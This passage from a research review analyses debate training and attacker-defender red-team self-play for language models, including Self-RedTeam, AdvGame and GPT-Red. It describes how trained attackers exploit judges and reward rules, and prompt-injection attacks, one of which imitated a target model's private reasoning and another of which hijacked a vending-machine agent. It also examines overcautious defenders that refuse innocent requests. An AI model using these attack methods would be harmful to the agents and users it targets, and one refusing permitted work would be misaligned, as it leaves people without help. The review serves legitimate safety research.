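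The critic's role probably explains part of this. Arcadia's prompt forbade the critic to concede, so the critic attacked correct answers too, and the proposer could answer these false objections in a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues' critic could simply agree with a correct answer, which left less to rebut. Their debaters also wrote their rebuttals simultaneously, so the proposer never had a final turn to itself.

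The outcome measures also differ. Suppose a rebuttal raises the judge's score for a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.8. The judge would accept that answer either way, so its verdict stays the same. But if a wrong answer to the same question scores 0.7, the rebuttal moves the correct answer ahead of it, and best-of-N becomes more likely to select the correct one. Arcadia's method can therefore detect improvements that a count of right and wrong verdicts would miss.

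The training experiments suggest that a judge that reasons before deciding might also need rebuttals less. Arcadia tested this on the programming problems by letting its judge reason and averaging eight verdicts. This helped the judge when it saw only the answer, but hardly changed the results with a critic and rebuttal. So the judge's lack of reasoning probably doesn't explain why rebuttals helped on that task. It might explain the harm on the Lean proofs, where Arcadia did not repeat the test.

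### Does the critic need to improve?

Arcadia found that a prompted critic was about as useful as one selected for damaging critiques. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from preliminary training runs, in which a frozen critic was no better than having no critic.

One reason may be that Arcadia's ordinary critic was already unusually reliable. Each answer's score was an average over 50 critiques, so a single bad critique made little difference. A follow-up comment on the post reports that averaging more critiques had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging one had almost none except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. A training run that samples one critique per solution benefits much less from averaging, so it has more to gain from a critic that is reliable every time.

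The proposer's progress matters too. Arcadia's proposer chose among at most 20 answers to each question and had no chance to learn a frozen critic's weaknesses. Over a long training run, a proposer can find errors that the critic keeps missing and make more of them, but a critic that is also learning can respond. The Arcadia researchers similarly suggest that stricter selection among critiques may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary critic.

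The effect of selecting for persuasiveness also depends on whether the most persuasive critiques are true. Khan and colleagues' judge could rely on verified quotations, which gave the honest debater an advantage that grew with persuasiveness. Arcadia's judge had no such check, so selecting for persuasiveness could favour a real counterexample on one problem and a baseless objection on another, with little net effect.

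Researchers could test these explanations by taking solutions from several stages of a training run with a frozen critic, then applying nested best-of-N to new critiques of those solutions. If the proposer's adaptation is the correct explanation, stronger selection among critiques should help more with later solutions than with early ones. Running the test with one critique per solution and again with 50 would show how much of the benefit comes from averaging.

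## Red-team games between an attacker and a defender

The debate experiments used questions with known answers, so researchers could count how often a player fooled the judge. Red teaming has no known answers, so researchers can check a classifier's labels only against another classifier, a language model or a person. A defender may score better because it has become safer, because it has learned to exploit the classifier, or just because it refuses more requests.

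### Attackers trained against a fixed target

The simplest approach trains only the attacker. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a fixed model, rewarding the attacker when a classifier rated the model's replies as toxic. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an attacker trained this way overfits to its reward and repeats nearly the same successful attack. An attacker given only instructions and no training writes more varied attacks, but few of them work.

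Such a reward does not discourage repetition. Suppose one attack works 90 percent of the time and 20 others each work 80 percent of the time. Because the target never changes, the first attack keeps working, and the attacker gets the most reward by always using it, although a developer would learn more from seeing all 21.

Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, separated the choice of goal from the writing of the attack. A language model first listed many goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. The attacker then trained on all of them, and its reward was the probability that a judge model gave to "yes". For unsafe content, the researchers averaged this probability with the score from a general moderation classifier, so a reply that scored well on only one of the two could still get up to half the reward. The attacks now covered many subjects but still relied on a few tactics, so the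 researchers let the attacker make several attempts in a row and rewarded it for succeeding in a different style from its earlier attempts. They report that the attacks still worked and were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods.

A defender that learns can also keep the attacks varied, because old attacks stop working. Liu and colleagues compared an attacker trained against a fixed defender with one trained alongside a learning defender. They sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics and found that a single tactic made up 86.3 percent of attacks against the fixed defender, while none made up more than 30 percent against the learning defender.

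The attacker with the fixed target also won partly by changing what the requests asked for. It was supposed to keep the intent of each request it rewrote, but the share of its rewrites that did so fell to about 60 percent.

### Rewards in Self-RedTeam

In Self-RedTeam, a system by Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. Each role reasons privately before it writes anything the other can read. Half of the original requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. The WildGuard classifier supplies the verdicts.

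The defender earns h for a harmless reply and loses h for a harmful one. It also earns r for refusing a harmful request or answering an innocent one, and loses r for doing the opposite. The attacker's game reward is the negative of the total:

| Request | Defender's reply | Defender's reward | If h = r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r | 2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − r | 0 |
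| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − r | −2 |
| Innocent | Harmless answer | h + r | 2 |
| Innocent | Refusal | h − r | 0 |
| Innocent | Harmful answer | −h + r | 0 |

When harmful and innocent requests are equally common, a defender that refuses everything averages h, which is half of the maximum when h = r, while one that answers everything averages zero. Refusing is therefore safer for a defender that can't tell the two kinds apart.

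The same payoffs show how much doubt should make the defender refuse. Let p be its estimate of the probability that a request is harmful, and assume that answering a harmful request produces a harmful reply. Answering then earns (1 − 2p)(h + r) on average, and refusing earns h − (1 − 2p)r. Answering is better only if

p < r / (h + 2r)

When h = r, this limit is one third, so the defender should refuse a request with a 40 percent chance of being harmful, even though it is probably innocent. (This calculation is original.) The attacker can exploit this caution by making innocent requests look suspicious, and the defender can end up refusing too much even if the classifier makes no mistakes.

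The attacker has an easier way to exploit a defender that refuses too often. It can turn a harmful request into an innocent one, which raises its game reward by 2r. Self-RedTeam discourages this with a separate reward for keeping the original intent, which the attacker loses if the classifier puts the rewritten request in a different category. This works only if the classifier detects the change and the attacker loses more than 2r.

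### Less harm and more refusals

Liu and colleagues trained five models from the Llama and Qwen families. One of their tests used WildJailbreak, which includes harmful requests disguised as innocent and innocent requests that look harmful. These are the results for several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. "Chat data" means ordinary conversations, which the researchers mixed into some of the training to keep the model generally useful.

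| Version | Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests | Answers to suspicious-looking innocent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Defender trained alone, with chat data | 25.9% | 94.1% |
| Self-play, with chat data | 21.4% | 93.6% |
| Self-play, without chat data | 14.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-play, without chat data or private reasoning | 2.4% | 52.8% |

Each reduction in harm came with more refusals of innocent requests. The last version was by far the safest by the measure in the first column, but it refused nearly half of the innocent requests in this test.

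On XSTest, a set of plainly worded innocent questions that contain alarming words, the trained model answered 98.5 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for the original model. It had therefore not become unwilling to answer questions in general. It seems to have learned to refuse prompts written in the attackers' elaborate style, a problem that a test with only plain questions would not have revealed. This would make sense if a model that can't reason before answering has more trouble telling disguised harm from disguised innocence, so that refusing is more often its better option.

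The table also shows that training the defender alone on fixed requests, with the same chat data, produced most of the reduction in harm for this model, so the trained attacker added little. The attacker mattered more for Qwen2.5 14B. Harmful replies fell from 74.2 percent to 50.5 percent with the defender trained alone and to 37.2 percent with self-play. Answers to innocent requests fell from 99.2 percent to 98.8 percent with the defender trained alone and to 96.9 percent with self-play.

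### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support their method with a theorem about a simplified game. A reward model gives the defender −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, with 0 for a plain refusal, and the attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward. They prove that if the players reach an equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every possible request.

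The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some request. An attacker that sent only this request would hold the defender to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must hold it to −1 or lower. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy alone, and the pair is not an equilibrium.

"Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, which is assumed to be correct by definition, like the referee in the debate proofs. If the reward model rates some kind of harmful reply as safe, an equilibrium defender may give it, and if the reward model scores that reply above a refusal, the defender has an incentive to give it.

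The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't directly cover the rewards for formatting and for keeping a request's intent, which are outside the zero-sum game. The researchers treat these rewards as approximations of hard rules about what each player may do. The approximation becomes exact only as the penalties for breaking the rules grow without limit.

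The actual game reward needs a further condition. When the request is innocent, a harmful answer earns −h + r and a refusal earns h − r. The argument that the defender would rather refuse than do harm therefore works only if h is greater than r. If the two are equal, the defender earns the same from a harmful answer as from a refusal. (This condition is an original derivation.)

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, point out another gap in Liu and colleagues' guarantee, which holds only on average because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful requests, and the defender refuses them all and earns 0. If the attacker instead sent a particular innocent request, the defender would answer helpfully nine times in ten, earning 0.5 each time, and harmfully once in ten, earning −1. The defender would average 0.35, so the attacker has no reason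 to send that request, and the harmful answer can survive at equilibrium.

Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter definition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best possible reply to every request, including requests the attacker would never send. A defender with any chance of replying unsafely doesn't meet this definition, because it could do better by refusing. They prove that a defender that meets the definition gives only safe replies, provided a safe fallback always exists.

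### A defender that refuses everything

A safe defender can still be useless. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, show that a defender that refuses every request can satisfy Liu and colleagues' theorem. A simple version of the game has these rewards for the defender:

| | Harmful request | Innocent request |
|---|---|---|
| Defender refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Defender answers | −1 | +1 |

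If the attacker sends only harmful requests, the defender can't do better than refuse them all. The attacker can't do better by sending other requests, because a defender that refuses everything scores 0 on every request. These two strategies are therefore an equilibrium.

An ideal defender, which refuses harmful requests and answers innocent ones, is also part of an equilibrium. The attacker again sends only harmful requests, since an innocent one would earn the defender a point. The defender's reward is 0 in both equilibria, so we can't tell from the reward alone whether training has produced a useful assistant or one that refuses everything.

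Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out the useless defender in this example, because answering an innocent request earns more than refusing it. No training run can cover every possible request, so Self-RedTeam and the system of Wen and colleagues approximate this condition by making half of the original requests innocent and penalising refusals of them. This prevents blanket refusal from being the best strategy, but under the refusal threshold calculated above, the defender can still be quite cautious.

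Safety training can make a model refuse nearly every request. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method, latent adversarial training, on the same Llama model. It almost eliminated harmful replies, but the model went from answering 92.4 percent of innocent XSTest questions to answering 0.4 percent. With Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell from 94.8 to 55.2 percent.

### When attacker and defender share weights

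La Malfa and colleagues also argue that using one model for both roles weakens the attacker. Let r be the defender's reward, and let π be the probability that the shared model gives to a piece of text. When both roles train at once, the combined update follows the average of

r × [gradient of log π(reply | attack) − gradient of log π(attack)]

If the defender resists, r is positive. The update then makes its reply more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, r is negative and the update does the reverse. (As functions of the shared weights, the two players' objectives are exact opposites, so their full gradients would cancel. The formula avoids this by counting only the words each role wrote.)

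Separate models would make the same two changes, but in different sets of weights. In a shared model, each change also alters the other role. If the defender takes a step of size η along its own gradient, the attacker's objective changes by about

η × (attacker's gradient · defender's gradient)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. A negative product means that training the defender makes the attacker worse.

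Suppose a model has just two weights, the defender's gradient is (3, 1) and the attacker's is (−2, 1). With its own weights, the defender would improve by 3² + 1² = 10 units for a small step and the attacker by (−2)² + 1² = 5. In a shared model the combined update is (1, 2). The defender then improves by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 units, and the attacker by −2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 0. The defender makes half as much progress and the attacker makes none. (The numbers are invented.)

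Real gradients need not conflict this badly. The prompt specifies the model's role, and a large network may use largely different weights for each role. La Malfa and colleagues also object that a shared model learns to avoid attacks it already resists instead of finding stronger ones. Any attacker should learn to avoid attacks that fail, so this is a problem only if interference prevents it from finding stronger ones.

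Their remedy keeps one frozen base model and adds two adapters, small sets of extra weights, using a technique called LoRA. One adapter trains for attack and the other for defence. Even the largest adapters add only 1.8 to 3.3 percent to a model's weights. The researchers tested attackers on 100 harmful requests, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each attack had obtained real help:

| Size of the Qwen2.5 model | Shared-weight attacker against the original model | Adapter attacker against the original model | Shared-weight attacker against the adapter defender | Adapter attacker against the shared-weight defender |
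|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 18% | 35% | 6% | 17% |
| 7 billion | 9% | 24% | 6% | 18% |

The adapters produced stronger attackers at both sizes. Their attacks were also three to four times as long, and La Malfa and colleagues attribute much of the success to the attacks' length and more varied vocabulary.

A stronger attacker did not always train a safer defender. On WildJailbreak, the adapter method cut harmful replies from the 3-billion-parameter model to 72.1 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for Self-RedTeam. At 7 billion parameters, Self-RedTeam did slightly better, with 72.6 percent compared with 75.6 percent for the adapter method. At 14 billion, Self-RedTeam did better on most of the harm tests. All six defenders still answered at least 98 percent of WildJailbreak's innocent requests.

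These results fit the idea that small models have less capacity to keep the roles separate, but the methods differed in more than weight sharing. Self-RedTeam trained the whole model, while the new method trained small adapters added to a frozen model. A single adapter shared by both roles would be a better comparison. Adapter training also sometimes became unstable, and the model produced nonsense, such as a long row of exclamation marks.

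Using separate models for the attacker and defender has a practical advantage at the start of training. A model with ordinary safety training may refuse to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues therefore started their attacker from a copy of Llama whose safety training had been removed. Wen and colleagues first taught their attacker from worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. Either step would be awkward if the same model also had to defend.

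### Winning by producing nonsense

In AdvGame, a system by Paulus and colleagues, the defender should answer innocent requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. A judge model compares two replies and picks the more helpful one if the request is innocent, or the better deflection if it is harmful.

If the attacker's reward simply inverted these verdicts, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which would teach the defender little about resisting real attacks. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker only for the specific mistake it is supposed to cause. Scoring each reply 1 if it fits a description and 0 if it doesn't shows the difference:

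| Request | Defender's reply | Attacker's payoff if inverted | Attacker's payoff in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflects | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Helps | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent | Helps | −1 | 0 |
| Innocent | Deflects | 0 | 1 |
| Innocent | Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Under inverted payoffs, a gibberish reply rewards the attacker as much as a harmful one. The judge is right to rate gibberish as a bad reply, but the payoff rule is flawed because it counts every bad reply as a successful attack. The exploit is therefore more like riding boxes in hide-and-seek than fooling a debate judge. Paulus and colleagues' main ablations varied other parts of the system, so it is unclear how much the new payoffs contributed to their results.

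The judge also sees only the original request and the defender's replies, not the attack, so the attacker can't add text designed to sway the judge. This creates a new loophole, because the attacker could turn an innocent request into an innocent request about something else. The defender would answer properly, but the judge would compare the answer with the original request and could mistake it for a deflection.

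A faithfulness check closes this loophole. The judge model, given different instructions, reads the original request and the attack and decides whether they ask for the same thing. A faithful attack always ranks above an unfaithful one, and the defender doesn't train on replies to unfaithful attacks. Because the judge has to read the attack, the attacker might still learn to deceive it. Wen and colleagues' attacker has no such check in its reward. Their formula bases the refusal reward on the original request, so if the attacker turned an innocent request into a truly harmful one, the defender could lose reward whether it refused or helped.

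Hiding the attack from the judge restrains only the attacker. The defender writes last, and its reply is the only text from either player that the main judge reads. If a certain tone or format makes a harmful reply look like a deflection, the defender can learn to use it.

### Comparing replies and averaging weights

AdvGame's judge compares pairs because Paulus and colleagues think language models are better at choosing between two replies than at scoring replies consistently across requests. In the main version, the defender writes two replies to each attack, and training makes the one the judge prefers more likely relative to the other. The attacker also writes two attacks. If both are faithful, the judge compares the better reply to the first attack with the better reply to the second, so the attacker has to beat a slightly improved version of the defender.

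When Paulus and colleagues replaced the comparisons with individual scores, both players' reward curves looked better, but the defender did worse on separate tests of safety and general ability. They take this as a sign of reward hacking. Different judges produced the curves, so the curves are not directly comparable, and the separate tests are the stronger evidence.

Comparing solutions made exploitation worse in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, perhaps because two solutions are often both right or both wrong. Comparing two deflections is still informative because they can differ in helpfulness or safety.

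The last remedy is to generate training games with a running average of each model's recent weights. The average changes more slowly than the latest weights, so neither player trains against an opponent whose behavior has suddenly changed. The defender was less safe when the games used the latest weights instead. It was also more vulnerable when the researchers trained the attacker only to follow the required format and not to get better at attacking.

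### What AdvGame gained and lost

Paulus and colleagues tested their defenders with GPT-4o as the judge. The DPO-MD and IPO-MD versions of AdvGame both use comparisons and averaged weights but have different loss functions. The GRPO version uses individual scores.

| Model and training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Innocent requests answered, WildJailbreak | Innocent requests answered, XSTest |
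|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 58.6% | 98.8% | 84.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| AdvGame, DPO-MD | 6.4% | 69.9% | 88.0% |
| AdvGame, IPO-MD | 6.3% | 78.8% | 89.6% |
| AdvGame, GRPO | 1.5% | 45.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 69.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame, DPO-MD | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGame, IPO-MD | 7.8% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
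| AdvGame, GRPO | 22.3% | 93.6% | 85.2% |

The Qwen results are impressive because DPO-MD cut harmful replies by almost 90% while compliance fell by less than 6 percentage points. For Llama, the version with the fewest harmful replies also refused more than half of the innocent requests. AdvGame's Llama defenders answered most of the plain questions in XSTest, so, like the Self-RedTeam model without private reasoning, they mainly refused requests that resembled attacks.

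The effect of these extra refusals depends on how common such requests are. If each model received 1,000 requests written in WildJailbreak's suspicious style, 10 of them harmful, the original Llama model would give about six harmful replies and refuse 12 innocent requests. The DPO-MD version would give about one harmful reply and refuse 298 innocent requests. These figures are this report's own calculation. Ordinary users rarely write this way, so the model should refuse far fewer innocent requests in normal use.

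Self-RedTeam does much worse here than in Liu and colleagues' tests, where the same Llama model answered 93.6 percent of the innocent requests. The choice of judge probably isn't the main reason, since both teams found that the original model answered between 98 and 99 percent. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version from the published code, and it also lost more than half of its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction-following, while Liu and colleagues' version lost about an eighth. The retrained model may have lacked the optional chat data, but that might not explain the whole difference. The comparison between the two methods is therefore less certain for Llama than for Qwen, where Paulus and colleagues used the model Liu and colleagues had trained.

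Fixed test requests can also make a defender look safer than it is, so Paulus and colleagues ran attack programs that adapt to each model. One of them, PAIR, repeatedly rewrites a request in readable language. It succeeded 45 percent of the time against the original Qwen model, 37.2 percent against Self-RedTeam and 7.2 percent against DPO-MD. Another, GCG, searches for strings of characters that may make no sense to a person. AdvGame's attacker never practises this, because its training keeps it close to ordinary language. DPO-MD's large advantage over Self-RedTeam disappeared under GCG, which succeeded 25.3 percent of the time against DPO-MD and 23.4 percent against Self-RedTeam.

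### Checking one classifier with another

A defender that has learned to exploit its training classifier will look safe in any test that uses the same classifier. Wen and colleagues use a classifier called Qwen3Guard to train their models and, in most cases, to test them, though they also compare its verdicts with GPT-4o's. They report in their abstract that defence improved with no loss of helpfulness, but the tests that use Qwen3Guard can't rule out exploitation.

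Liu and colleagues give three reasons to think that their defender did not merely exploit WildGuard. First, they trained another defender with Qwen3Guard, and it did better than the WildGuard-trained one on eight of 11 measures, even when WildGuard did the scoring. If the original defender had relied heavily on WildGuard's blind spots, it should have done better. Second, the original defender resisted adaptive attacks when other models were the judges. With Qwen2.5 14B, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 percent. Third, it improved on sets of requests that come with their own labels.

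The first two reasons are good evidence against a trick that works on only one classifier, but weaker evidence against one that works on several. Zhou's player, for example, became better at fooling judges that it hadn't trained against. Safety classifiers might all accept a harmful reply that opens with a warning or sounds responsible. The labels in the third reason show which requests are harmful, but someone or something still has to decide whether each reply was a refusal.

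People could read a sample of the replies that every classifier accepted, though they would disagree about some. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) instead trains the evaluator as a third role, on the grounds that a fixed evaluator can't provide reliable alignment for long. As with the other judges that learn during training, how well the trained evaluator works depends on where its labels come from.

### GPT-Red and attacks with a checkable goal

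The referee's job is easier when an attack has a concrete goal. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* described an attacker trained mainly for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read while doing a task for somebody else. Each training scenario specifies what GPT-Red can change and what counts as success. For example, whether an agent sent a private file to an outside address is much less open to interpretation than whether a paragraph is harmful.

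GPT-Red trained against a varied population of defenders. It earned reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. A defender that refused to do anything would resist every attack but lose the task reward, so the useless equilibrium that La Malfa and colleagues describe should be much less attractive here. A defender can be both safe and useful if it ignores the injected instructions and finishes its task.

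The attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. In another test, after practising on a simulated copy, it took control of a vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office, changed the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

An early version of GPT-Red learned to inject text that imitates the target model's private reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' proposer learned a similar trick, writing approving comments in the judge's name. GPT-Red's imitation attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol, whose training included attacks by GPT-Red. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

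OpenAI tested for excessive refusals and says that normal capabilities were unaffected, but it gives no figures. Such figures matter because Llama lost capability under AdvGame, although the reward for finishing the task makes a similar loss less likely here.

The 0.05 percent figure has another limitation. GPT-Red had finished training before it produced attacks for GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 was learning to resist an attacker that no longer adapted to it. In Go, KataGo learned to defeat the adversaries it had trained against, but newly trained ones still found ways to win. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would be to resume GPT-Red's training against it and measure how much computing power GPT-Red needs before its attacks start to work again.
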